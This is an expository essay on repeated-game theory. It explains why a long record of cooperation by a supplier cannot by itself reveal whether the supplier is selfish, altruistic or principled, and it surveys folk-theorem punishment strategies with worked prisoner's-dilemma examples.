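# What Repeated Good Behaviour Reveals About an Agent's Objectives in Repeated Games

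## Repeated games and the problem of inferring objectives

A repeated game models a relationship in which the same agents face the same choice many times and can base what they do now on what happened before. Suppose a supplier has shipped sound goods to one buyer for a hundred rounds, though it could have saved money in any round by shipping poor stock. The supplier may care how the buyer fares, or it may follow a rule of honest dealing whatever the cost. It may also expect the buyer to stop paying after the first bad shipment, and value the future trade more than one round's saving. The difference matters to the buyer because a supplier with only the last motive has little reason to stay honest once the trade is about to end. Rasmusen's (2005) textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* treats a similar case, the Klein-Leffler model of product quality, as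 a problem of reputation.

The buyer wants to know the supplier's objective. In game theory, this consists of a payoff function, which assigns a number to each outcome of a round, and the weight the supplier gives to later rounds.

### The stage game and its repetition

The stage game is the one-round game that the agents play again and again. It consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff that each player gets from every combination of actions. Suppose that the supplier must ship before it sees any payment and the buyer must pay before it can inspect the goods, so that in effect both move at once. The supplier's payoff comes first in each cell:

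| | Buyer pays (cooperates) | Buyer withholds payment (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier ships sound goods (cooperates) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Supplier ships poor goods (defects) | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs are T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. In a single round, the supplier does better by shipping poor goods whether the buyer pays (5 rather than 3) or not (1 rather than 0). The buyer likewise does better by not paying, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

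The payoffs in the table measure everything an agent cares about, which may include more than money. If the supplier disliked cheating, the 5 in the table would be lower, and if it disliked cheating enough, the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. So a buyer who knows the supplier's exact costs still does not know its payoffs.

A history is the full list of what both players did in all earlier rounds. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, sets out the standard case of perfect monitoring, in which every player sees the whole history. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, including those that never occur. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. The number of strategies grows very fast with the number of rounds. Rasmusen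 puts it at over two billion per player for a five-round prisoner's dilemma. That figure matches a count of the rules that depend only on the partner's past moves, since there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 such histories, and two choices at each give 2³¹ rules.

A hundred rounds of mutual cooperation show only how the supplier acts when nobody has yet cheated. Two grim-trigger players would produce this record, and so would two tit-for-tat players.

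To compare strategies, the players need a way to add up payoffs over time. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's, and a patient agent has a δ near 1. If the round payoffs are u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, the average discounted payoff is

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

*Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Manea, 2016) explains that the factor 1 − δ puts the repeated game on the same scale as a single round, so that 3 in every round is worth 3. If the supplier cheats a buyer who plays grim trigger, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. With δ = 0.9, cheating is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, far below the 3 from staying honest. With δ = 0.3, it is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, which is more than the supplier gets from staying honest. Two suppliers with the same payoff table can therefore behave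 in opposite ways, so the discount factor has to count as part of the objective.

The same δ can also stand for the chance that the game continues, as Ali points out. A supplier that values next month's profit as much as this month's, but sees a one-in-ten chance each round that the contract will end, acts as if its δ were 0.9. It matters that this chance stays constant. If both sides know that the trade must stop by a fixed date, the time left shrinks towards zero and the game behaves like a finite one. Rasmusen shows that in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, the only equilibrium outcome is defection throughout. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the round before it brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

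### Minmax payoffs and equilibrium

Threats can deter an agent only to the extent that the other players can lower its payoff. An agent's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. The supplier's best reply is to ship poor goods whether or not the buyer pays. This gives the supplier 5 if the buyer pays and 1 if the buyer withholds payment, so its minmax payoff is 1. The buyer cannot lower this by randomizing, because if it pays with probability q, the supplier can get 1 + 4q by shipping poor goods, which is lowest at q = 0. By symmetry, the buyer's minmax payoff is also 1.

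In other games, randomizing helps the punisher. Manea gives the example of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. An opponent who must commit to one side concedes a payoff of 1, while one who picks each side with equal probability concedes 0.

A payoff combination is feasible if some mix of outcomes yields it. For instance, (4, 1.5) is feasible because it lies halfway between (3, 3) and (5, 0), and the players could reach it by using a public coin toss each round to choose between those two outcomes. A combination is individually rational if it gives every player more than its minmax payoff. (Some texts allow equality and call the version used here strict.) In the running example, the combinations that are both feasible and individually rational fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓),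 excluding the two edges on which a player gets exactly 1. The outcome (5, 0) is feasible but lies outside the region because the buyer would do better by withholding payment forever.

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. Each player gets at least its minmax payoff in such an equilibrium, since it could always make its best reply in each round separately. However, a Nash equilibrium can rely on threats that a player would not want to carry out. Suppose that both sides play tit-for-tat with δ = 0.9. Neither gains by cheating, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the supplier did cheat once, tit-for-tat would require the buyer to retaliate, and the two would then take turns cheating each other. The buyer would do better to overlook the lapse, which would bring back 3 in every round, than to retaliate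 and start a sequence worth about 2.6.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases because it requires that no player gain by deviating after any history, including histories that never occur. Grim trigger is subgame-perfect at δ = 0.9, since once both sides expect defection forever, neither gains by cooperating alone.

Even this stricter standard allows many outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that sufficiently patient players in a two-player game can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs in subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) lists two common complaints about discounted repeated games: the theory typically cannot rule out any combination of actions, and its predictions depend on the players' common knowledge of the exact discount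 factor. An outside observer faces a harder problem than the players, since it usually has to infer the discount factor too.

### From behaviour back to objectives

Most game theory starts with payoffs and derives behaviour from them. The buyer instead has to work out which objectives could have produced a record of play, given the rules of the game. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, describe this as the central question of inverse game theory. They consider two players whose actions come from an equilibrium of an unknown one-round game, and look for every payoff table under which that play is an equilibrium.

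Economists have long inferred objectives from choices, an approach called revealed preference. They do so because, as Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2018) observe in *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games*, economists can see how people and organizations act but not their payoffs. The paper concludes that payoffs have no empirical meaning of their own. A payoff function is then a theoretical construct, and the data are rationalizable if some such function would make the observed choices optimal.

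The approach has content because it can fail to find an explanation. Suppose that in a one-off deal a supplier ships sound goods to a buyer who pays, but in an identical deal ships poor ones. No payoff table can make each choice strictly better than the other. The approach can also allow trivial explanations. If the supplier's payoff is always zero, every choice is equally good, so the payoff table is consistent with any conduct. Barman and colleagues exclude such explanations by requiring each observed choice to be strictly better than its alternatives.

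The supplier's hundred honest deals imply that it gets more from honesty than from cheating a buyer who pays (R > T) only if it treats each deal in isolation. A supplier that looks ahead may be honest even when T exceeds R. With T = 5, R = 3 and δ = 0.9, for example, it would ship the same sound goods to a buyer who plays grim trigger.

### What it means to identify an objective

In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2019) counts over two dozen terms for kinds of identification in econometrics. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call two structures observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of observable data, and call a model identifiable if no two distinct structures in it are observationally equivalent. The supplier's objective is identified if only one objective is consistent with the data, ignoring differences that do not affect choice. If the objective cannot be identified,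 we are left with the identified set, which contains every objective consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. This set may still be small enough to be useful. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) measures its size by its diameter, roughly the distance between the two most different games that fit the observations. If the diameter is small, any game in the set is close to the true one.

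The changes to payoffs that make no difference to behaviour are changes of scale and origin. If all the supplier's payoffs are multiplied by 10 and then increased by 20, 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 70, 50, 30 and 20. Every strategy's average discounted payoff changes in the same way, so the ranking of strategies and the supplier's choices stay the same, and no behaviour could distinguish the two sets of numbers. Economists call this a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example. Because each player's payoffs can be rescaled separately without affecting behaviour, choices alone cannot show whether the supplier gains more from the trade than the buyer does.

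The spacing between payoffs matters as well as their order. If T rises from 5 to 50, the order of the four outcomes is unchanged, but cheating a grim-trigger buyer at δ = 0.9 is now worth 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9, compared with 3 for continued cooperation.

Identification concerns what could be learned from unlimited data, and a hundred rounds are only a sample. In one-round equilibrium play, a sample can reveal far less than unlimited data would, as an example from Barbara and colleagues shows. If a player always picks the same action, that action must be at least as good as the alternative. If the player deliberately randomizes and picks the alternative even once in a million rounds, the two actions must be equally good, because a player that preferred one would never mix them. A hundred observations will almost certainly look the same in both cases, though the sets of payoffs consistent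 with each case are very different.

### Three kinds of data

How much the identified set shrinks depends on what the observer sees. The buyer in the example has a record of every move the two sides made, in order. This is on-path behaviour, meaning what actually happens. The record does not include off-path behaviour, which is what an agent would do after histories that do not occur, such as how the supplier would react to a missed payment when the buyer has never missed one.

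A regulator might instead know how often each combination of actions occurs across many games, for example the share of all deals in a trade in which the supplier ships sound goods and the buyer pays. Abito and Chen (2021), in *How much can we identify from repeated games?*, use such frequencies and assume nothing about which subgame-perfect equilibrium the players have settled on. In their prisoner's dilemma, T is 2, P is 0 and S is −1, while the reward for mutual cooperation is an unknown number α between 0.5 and 2. If the players always cooperate and the observer knows that δ is 0.5, the identified set for α runs from about 0.73 to 2, which rules out roughly 15 per cent of the original range. In this simple version, the exact frequencies add nothing to knowing which combinations of actions ever occur, because the theory does not specify how often players select one equilibrium over another.

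An observer can learn much more by comparing games. An earlier draft of the same work, Abito (2015), uses a game with T = 10, P = 0, R = α and S = α − 5, where α lies between 0 and 5. If the observer knows that the players use grim trigger and that δ is 0.7, constant cooperation shows only that α is above 3. But suppose the observer sees many pairs of players with different known discount factors, and the pairs cooperate when δ is above 0.6 but not when it is below. Cooperation and cheating must then be equally good at δ = 0.6, so α is exactly 0.4 × 10 = 4. This works only if all the pairs share the same α and the same strategy, which the observer would have to assume or establish separately.

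The most informative data would be the agent's best-response correspondence, which lists its best strategies against every strategy the others might use. For the supplier, this includes its best reply to a buyer who always pays, to one who never pays, and to one who forgives a single bad shipment. Lee and Stewart (2016), in *Identification of payoffs in repeated games*, prove that under a weak condition this list determines payoffs up to scale and origin, provided that the game is long enough and the players are patient enough. Abito and Chen doubt that anyone could observe the list, because it covers actions at every possible history, including those that never occur in actual play. The buyer with a hundred good deliveries has seen only the supplier's reply to the buyer's own strategy, and only while neither side cheated.

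## Different objectives that produce the same good conduct

Suppose the buyer plays grim trigger, so one bad shipment permanently ends its payments, and the supplier knows this. The buyer's ledger shows a hundred rounds in which the supplier shipped sound goods and the buyer paid. At least three kinds of supplier could have produced this record. A selfish supplier cares only about its own payoff but is patient enough to value future trade. An altruistic supplier also cares how the buyer fares. A principled supplier gets a fixed satisfaction from dealing honestly, regardless of how that affects the buyer.

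| What happens in the round | Selfish supplier's payoff | Altruistic supplier's payoff | Principled supplier's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound goods, buyer pays | 3 | 3 + 3w | 3 + b |
| Poor goods, buyer pays | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Poor goods, buyer withholds | 1 | 1 + w | 1 |
| Sound goods, buyer withholds | 0 | 5w | b |

The altruistic supplier values each unit of the buyer's payoff at w, and the principled supplier gets a bonus b whenever it ships sound goods. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) models altruism in the prisoner's dilemma the same way, by adding a weighted share of the partner's payoff to the player's own. If w and b are above zero, no change of scale and origin turns one column into another, so the columns represent different objectives rather than one objective in different units.

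### The selfish supplier

If the selfish supplier stays honest, it gets 3 in every round. If it cheats, it gets 5 once. The buyer then withholds payment forever, and the best the supplier can do is to ship poor goods for 1 a round. Cheating is therefore worth 5(1 − δ) + 1δ = 5 − 4δ on average. Honesty is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5. In terms of the general payoffs, the condition is

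δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the one-round gain from cheating, which is 2. The denominator is this gain plus the loss in each later round, R − P, which is also 2. Since the gain and the loss are equal, the supplier stays honest only if all the later rounds together weigh at least as much as the present one, which is true when δ is at least 0.5.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, write the same condition with one fewer number. They rescale payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. If g is the extra gain from cheating a cooperator, the threshold is g/(1 + g). In the running example, subtracting 1 from every payoff and dividing by 2 turns T = 5 into 2, so g is 1 and the threshold is again 0.5. Rasmusen also gets 0.5, from payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, because g is 1 there too. The same is true of Duffy, Hopkins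 and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, who use payoffs of 120, 75 and 30 in a game against a computer that the players know follows grim trigger.

S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, does not affect the threshold, because the selfish supplier knows what the buyer will do and so never ships sound goods to a buyer who withholds payment.

The threshold depends on the buyer's strategy. If the buyer played tit-for-tat instead of grim trigger, the supplier could cheat once, send one sound shipment without payment, and then return to 3 a round. Over the two rounds affected, it would get 5 + 0δ rather than 3 + 3δ, so it stays honest only if δ is at least 2/3. Grim trigger is the heaviest punishment possible, as Rasmusen notes, so an outsider who knows that the supplier is selfish but not how the buyer would have reacted can conclude only that δ is at least 0.5.

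### Trading patience against concern for the buyer

For the altruistic supplier, the ledger constrains w and δ together. The following calculation illustrates this with the running payoffs and does not estimate anyone's actual objective. It considers weights w from 0, where the supplier is selfish, to 1, where it cares about the buyer as much as about itself.

Honesty is worth 3 + 3w a round to the supplier. Cheating is worth 5 in the first round, because the buyer gets nothing for the supplier to value. The payoff in later rounds depends on how the supplier treats a buyer who has stopped paying. With such a buyer, shipping poor goods is worth 1 + w a round and shipping sound goods is worth 5w. Sound goods lower the supplier's own payoff by 1 and raise the buyer's by 4, so the supplier does better by shipping them if w exceeds 1/4. Above this weight, the supplier would keep cooperating with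 a partner that punishes it.

This gives two conditions for staying honest. If w is at most 1/4, the supplier compares 3 + 3w with 5(1 − δ) + δ(1 + w). If w is at least 1/4, it compares 3 + 3w with 5(1 − δ) + 5wδ. Solving each for w gives the region consistent with the ledger:

- for δ from 0 to 1/3, w must be at least (2 − 5δ)/(3 − 5δ);
- for δ from 1/3 to 1/2, w must be at least (2 − 4δ)/(3 − δ);
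- for δ above 1/2, any w from 0 to 1 will do.

| Discount factor δ | Smallest w consistent with the ledger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

The end points agree with simpler calculations. At δ = 0 the supplier ignores the future, so it is honest only if 3 + 3w is at least 5, which means w must be at least 2/3. At δ = 0.5 even a selfish supplier is willing to be honest, so the smallest w is 0.

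The boundary has a kink at w = 1/4, where both formulas give δ = 1/3. Below this weight, more concern for the buyer strengthens the case for honesty by shrinking the one-round gain from cheating, 2 − 3w, and raising the loss in each later round, 2 + 2w. The later loss rises because the supplier minds that the buyer is worse off too. Above 1/4, the later loss is 3 − 2w, which falls as w rises, because the supplier is willing to send sound goods for nothing and minds doing so less the more it cares about the buyer. An increase in w therefore lowers the required δ by less just above the kink than just below it, and a small increase in δ lowers the required w by twice as much.

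A supplier with a weight well above 1 can prefer to cheat out of generosity. With w = 2 and δ = 0.9, it gets 9 a round from mutual cooperation. If it cheats once on purpose, the buyer stops paying, and the supplier can then send free goods forever. This gives it a discounted average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 a round.

Hashidate's analysis of the one-round game contains the same two weights, 1/4 and 2/3, as (P − S)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). In that game they apply to the opponent's altruism, because a player who randomizes in equilibrium must do so at a rate that leaves the opponent indifferent. Here they apply to the supplier's own altruism, because the buyer's strategy is fixed.

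The downward slope of the boundary is an instance of a more general finding. In *Patience or Fairness?*, Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012) study players who dislike unequal payoffs and find that fairness acts as a "substitute" for patience, because it sustains cooperation at lower discount factors. They also examine when patience alone can explain the cooperation observed in experiments and when fairness is needed as well. In the illustration, patience alone can explain the ledger if δ is at least 0.5. Below that, the supplier must also care about the buyer, and at δ = 0 only concern for the buyer can explain the ledger.

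If all combinations of w and δ between 0 and 1 form a square, the ledger rules out about 19 per cent of the square, in the corner where the supplier is both impatient and nearly indifferent to the buyer. This share is not a probability, since some combinations may be far more common than others. The remaining 81 per cent includes suppliers who don't care about the buyer at all and suppliers who don't care about the future.

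### The principled supplier

If b is at least 2, the principled supplier gets at least 5 from dealing honestly with a paying buyer, and cheating would bring 5. It therefore has no reason to cheat at any discount factor, including zero. It would also ship sound goods to a buyer who withholds payment, because b exceeds the 1 it would get from shipping poor ones.

A smaller bonus is enough if the supplier is somewhat patient. With b = 1 and δ = 0.25, honesty is worth 4 a round, and cheating is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4, so the supplier is just willing to be honest. It would cheat if it lost either the bonus or the patience, so its honesty can't be attributed to its principles or its prospects alone.

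### Why a longer record does not help

If the buyer plays grim trigger, a hundred honest rounds are no more informative about the supplier than one. After ninety-nine good shipments the buyer is still paying, a bad shipment would still end the trade, and the supplier weighs the same gain against the same losses as it did at the start. Duffy and colleagues note that in their own experiment, where the chance of continuing is constant, if cooperation is optimal in the first round, it is optimal in every later one.

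A supplier that stood to gain from cheating would do so at the first delivery, because the future it faces looks the same in every round and waiting only shrinks the gain. For a selfish supplier with δ = 0.4, cheating at once is worth 3.4 on average and honesty is worth 3, a gain of 0.4. If it plans to cheat ten rounds later instead, the gain is now worth only 0.4 × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.00004. A supplier that is honest at the first delivery therefore has no reason to cheat later, and the (w, δ) region after a hundred rounds is the same as the region after one.

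This argument assumes that the supplier always does what is best for it. If suppliers make mistakes, the first good shipment could be an accident, and a longer record helps rule that out. But a longer record still doesn't distinguish the three suppliers, because all of them would have kept shipping sound goods. An observer who initially assigned probabilities to the three would therefore have no reason to change them. A change in circumstances, such as an announced final delivery, could distinguish them.

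### What the supplier believes about the buyer

So far the supplier has been certain that it faces grim trigger. Real suppliers rarely are, and their beliefs add a third unknown to the two in the region. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder use a threshold for δ from earlier work. For a selfish player who thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, the threshold is (g + l)/(1 + g + l), where l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. In the running example l is 0.5, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A selfish supplier with δ = 0.55 would be honest if it trusted the buyer to start by paying, but would cheat from the first round if it thought the chance of that was only even.

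Doubt about payment can also lower the altruism a supplier needs to act honestly. In a single round, an altruistic supplier that is sure of payment needs a weight of 2/3 to ship sound goods, but one that thinks payment and non-payment equally likely needs only 3/7. This is because the supplier gains 2 and the buyer loses 3 when it cheats a buyer who pays, whereas it gains only 1 and the buyer loses 4 when the buyer withholds payment. Hashidate concludes that equally altruistic people may cooperate at different rates in identical situations because they expect different things of each other. An observer who reads the buyer's ledger as evidence of the supplier's objective therefore has to assume something about what the supplier expected.

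### Actions and strategies

"Good conduct" can mean an agent's actions or the strategy behind them. The ledger shows that the supplier shipped sound goods a hundred times, but not which strategy it was following. Against a grim-trigger buyer, an altruistic supplier does best by playing grim trigger itself if w is below 1/4, and by always shipping sound goods if w is above 1/4. The same holds for the principled supplier, with b in place of w and a threshold of 1.

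| Supplier (all consistent with the ledger) | If the buyer stopped paying |
|---|---|
| Selfish, δ = 0.9 | Ships poor goods |
| Altruistic, w = 0.2, δ = 0.9 | Ships poor goods |
| Altruistic, w = 0.6, δ = 0.2 | Goes on shipping sound goods |
| Principled, b = 2.5, δ = 0 | Goes on shipping sound goods |

If the buyer learned the supplier's strategy, it could rule out part of the region but would still not know the objective. A supplier that plays grim trigger may be selfish or mildly altruistic, and its δ could be anything from 1/3 upwards, depending on w. A supplier that always cooperates may care about the buyer or about honest dealing.

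Researchers face this problem even in the laboratory. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder note that some studies estimate participants' strategies from their actions, while others ask participants to state them directly. Estimation depends on someone having defected. After unbroken cooperation, for example, tit-for-tat and grim trigger first prescribe different moves when the agent has just defected on a partner who cooperated. In the experiments that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder analyse, only about 14 per cent of observations follow a round in which one player cooperated and the other defected, and the buyer's ledger contains no such rounds.

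A supplier that ships sound goods whatever the buyer does is safe to trade with, but it cannot threaten to retaliate if the buyer stops paying. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements for this reason, as they may be very reluctant to punish a betrayal. A selfish buyer who took the hundred good shipments as proof of unconditional honesty would be tempted to stop paying. Against the suppliers in the last two rows of the table, the buyer would then receive 5 a round instead of 3. Against those in the first two, it would gain 2 once and lose 2 in every later round.

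## How future punishment supports almost any conduct

A selfish supplier ships sound goods if it expects a bad shipment to end the trade. Patient agents can use the same kind of threat to hold each other to many other kinds of conduct, including conduct that heavily favours one side. The folk theorem, which is a family of results, describes the range of conduct that can be sustained this way. It got its name because game theorists knew the first of these results in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

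Every version starts with a prescribed path, which sets out what the players do in each round as long as nobody departs from it. The other players punish anyone who departs. The stricter versions also give them a reason to carry out the punishment, which accounts for most of the difficulty.

### Punishing forever

The oldest version of the folk theorem concerns Nash equilibrium. For any feasible and individually rational combination of payoffs, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives the players exactly those payoffs on average, if they are patient enough. Fudenberg and Maskin prove this with strategies in which the players follow a path that yields the payoffs, and if one of them leaves it, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff forever.

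Let v be a player's average payoff on the path, m its minmax payoff, and G the most it could gain in a single round by leaving the path. The player stays on the path if

(1 − δ)G ≤ δ(v − m).

The left side is the one-round gain and the right side is the loss in all later rounds, each weighted by the discount factor. Individual rationality means v is greater than m, so the right side is positive. As δ approaches 1, the left side shrinks towards zero, so a high enough δ below 1 always satisfies the condition. For mutual cooperation in the supplier's game, G and v − m are both 2, so the threshold is again 0.5.

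Aumann (2005) illustrates the theorem in his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, with a game between Rowena and Colin. Rowena divides some money either evenly, which gives each of them 10, or greedily, which gives her 100 and Colin 1. At the same time, Colin decides whether to accept the division or to punish, which leaves both with nothing. In a single round, Rowena divides greedily and Colin accepts. If they play repeatedly, Colin can threaten to punish in every round after the first greedy division. A greedy division would then gain Rowena 90 once but lose her 10 in each later round, so she divides evenly if 90(1 − δ) ≤ 10δ, or δ ≥ 0.9.

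But once Rowena has been greedy, carrying out the threat gives Colin 0 in every round, while accepting would give him at least 1. If Rowena realizes this, she has no reason to take the threat seriously. The strategies still form a Nash equilibrium, because Colin never has to punish Rowena as long as she divides evenly. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) calls this kind of threat empty and points out that the basic folk theorem depends on it.

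### Reverting to a one-shot equilibrium

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a punishment that doesn't have this problem. Suppose that the stage game has an equilibrium that pays a player y. After any departure from the path, everyone plays that equilibrium in every remaining round. The condition for staying on the path becomes

(1 − δ)G ≤ δ(v − y).

The punishment is credible because carrying it out is each player's best reply in every round. Modica (2025) explains in lecture notes that once the punishment begins, the others' future play no longer depends on what a player does today, so the player can do no better than its best reply now. In subgame-perfect equilibrium, patient players can therefore sustain any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than a one-shot equilibrium does. Fudenberg and Maskin note that Friedman was explicitly concerned only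 with Nash equilibrium, though his strategies also form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The threat of reverting to a one-shot equilibrium is credible, but it may be a mild punishment or no punishment at all. In Aumann's game, the one-shot equilibrium gives Rowena 100, so reverting to it would reward her for being greedy. Friedman's result therefore can't support the even division. In the supplier's game, the credible punishment is no milder than minmax punishment, because mutual defection is a one-shot equilibrium that also holds both sides to their minmax payoff of 1.

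### Punishing those who fail to punish

In 1976, Aumann and Lloyd Shapley showed that credible threats can support every individually rational outcome if players do not discount the future. Ariel Rubinstein independently proved a similar result at about the same time. The original papers, including Aumann and Shapley's *Long-Term Competition* (1994), appeared in print much later.

Without discounting, a temporary punishment can deter a player from leaving the path. If the player gains at most G by leaving and loses L in each round of punishment, more than G/L rounds outweigh the gain. In Aumann's game, the gain is 90 and the loss is 10 a round, so ten rounds are enough. Both players then return to the even division.

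Colin still needs a reason to punish for those ten rounds. If he doesn't, Rowena punishes him by dividing greedily, which holds him to 1 rather than 10. If she doesn't, he punishes her, and so on without end. Aumann compares this to a driver who does not bribe a policeman because he fears the policeman will report the bribe. The policeman refuses bribes because he fears the driver will report him, and the driver would report him because he fears getting into trouble for staying silent.

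The length of the punishments depends on how much the punishers suffer. In *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion* (Rubinstein, 1979), a player who shirks punishing someone else when k rounds remain is punished for roughly k times as long as a player who simply departs from the path. Each further level of shirking can therefore require a much longer punishment than the level before.

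This works only because the players are infinitely patient. Aumann and Shapley's players compare long-run averages, so no finite stretch of rounds matters to them. Rubinstein saw this as a drawback and used a more sensitive standard, under which a player prefers one stream of payoffs to another if the first stream's running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. Under this standard, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can still produce any outcome that gives every player strictly more than its minmax payoff. However, a loss in round one million still counts as much as a loss today.

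### Why longer punishments fail under discounting

With any δ below 1, distant rounds hardly count, so a very long punishment is not much worse than a long one. Fudenberg and Maskin show how this can make the chain of threats fail. In their example, two players choose between C and D. Each gets 1 if both choose C and −1 if both choose D. If they choose differently, the one who chose C gets 0 and the one who chose D gets −2. Each player's minmax payoff is 0, because a player facing D does best by choosing C. But the punisher must choose D and accept −2 to hold its partner to 0.

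Suppose the players want an average of 0.1 each. They can get it with a public lottery that tells both to play C in 55 per cent of rounds and D in the rest. When the lottery tells both to play D, a player gains 1 by switching to C. With δ = 0.99, Fudenberg and Maskin's inequalities imply that the other player must hold it to 0 for eleven rounds to cancel this gain. The punisher gets −2 in each of those rounds, so even with a return to 0.1 afterwards, punishing is worth about −0.12 on average. If it refuses to punish, its partner can never push it below 0, even by punishing it forever, so no threat can persuade it to go through with the eleven rounds.

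More patience only moves the problem to a later level of punishment. With δ = 0.999, the threat of a 274-round punishment is enough to make the first punisher carry out its punishment. But the player who must impose those 274 rounds expects an average payoff of about −0.40 from doing so, and again prefers to refuse. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that each further level of punishment requires a higher δ, and that these requirements approach 1. For any fixed δ below 1, there is therefore some level at which the punisher prefers to refuse.

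### Short punishments that both sides share

For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin replace the growing chain of punishments with a single punishment that is the same whoever departed and whatever happened before. After any departure, each player minmaxes the other for a fixed number of rounds, N, and then both return to the path. If either departs during the punishment, the N rounds start again.

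Let q be a player's payoff in a round of mutual minmaxing. At the start of the punishment, the player's average payoff from then on is

p = (1 − δᴺ)q + δᴺv.

Two conditions are then enough to make the strategies subgame-perfect:

- (1 − δ)G < δ(v − p), so that leaving the path does not pay;
- p > m, so that going through with the punishment is better than receiving the minmax payoff forever.

The second condition gives the players a reason to punish. A player who abandons the punishment gets at most m in that round, because its partner is minmaxing it, and must then start the N rounds again. A player who goes along with the punishment gets closer to the better payoffs that follow. N therefore has to be large enough to deter departures but small enough that returning to the path remains attractive. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that, for any feasible and individually rational payoffs in a two-player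 game, a suitable N exists whenever δ is close enough to 1.

In Aumann's game, mutual minmaxing means that Rowena divides greedily while Colin punishes, which gives both of them 0. At δ = 0.95, a 13-round punishment is worth about 5.1 to each player at its start, which is low enough to deter Rowena from being greedy, whereas she would still gain if it lasted only 12 rounds. Colin's minmax payoff is 1, so he prefers to complete the punishment if it lasts at most 44 rounds. Any punishment of 13 to 44 rounds is therefore both credible and long enough to deter her. In the example where longer punishments failed, a single round in which both play D is enough at δ = 0.99, because the punisher suffers −1 once instead of −2 eleven times.

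The players do not need to know δ exactly. A 13-round punishment in Aumann's game works for every δ from 0.95 up to 1. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* studies strategies like this, which remain optimal for every high enough discount factor. It proves a folk theorem for them when players see each other's actions, using an adjusted definition of the minmax payoff.

In some games, such as matching pennies, a player must randomize to minmax the other. Fudenberg and Maskin's proof at first assumes that the partner can later check both the randomization and the action it produced, but they then show that the result holds without this assumption. Their strategy relies on having only two players, because three or more may be unable to all minmax one another at once. With more than two players, the theorem needs the full-dimensionality condition.

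### An unequal bargain between supplier and buyer

If we plot the supplier's payoff horizontally and the buyer's vertically, the feasible payoffs in the running game form a kite with corners at (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5). Individual rationality rules out the two thin ends, where one side would get 1 or less, and leaves two thirds of the kite's area. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any pair of payoffs inside the remaining region.

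Take the point (4, 1.5), which is far better for the supplier than for the buyer. Suppose each round begins with a public coin toss. On heads, the supplier ships sound goods and the buyer pays. On tails, the supplier ships poor goods and the buyer still pays. The supplier then averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and the buyer (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. If either side departs from this arrangement, both defect forever.

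On tails, the supplier is already making its best reply, so it can't gain by changing its action. On heads, it could gain 2 by cheating but would lose 3 in each later round, so it stays honest if δ is at least 0.4.

The buyer needs more patience. By withholding payment, it could gain 1 on tails, when the supplier cheats, and 2 on heads, when the supplier is honest. Either way, it would lose only 0.5 in each later round, because mutual defection gives it 1 instead of 1.5. The buyer is therefore more tempted to leave the arrangement when the supplier is honest, and the condition for staying in that case, 2(1 − δ) ≤ 0.5δ, means that δ must be at least 0.8.

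With δ = 0.9, the buyer keeps paying for goods it knows to be poor in about half of all rounds, because it expects something worse if it stops. Its payoffs are the same as before, and it neither likes the supplier nor misunderstands the game.

The players don't need the coin. If they alternate instead, starting with an honest round, the supplier averages about 3.95 and the buyer 1.58 at δ = 0.9, and neither gains by deviating from this pattern. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that players can approximate any public lottery by taking turns, and that the approximation improves as they become more patient.

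### One objective and several kinds of conduct

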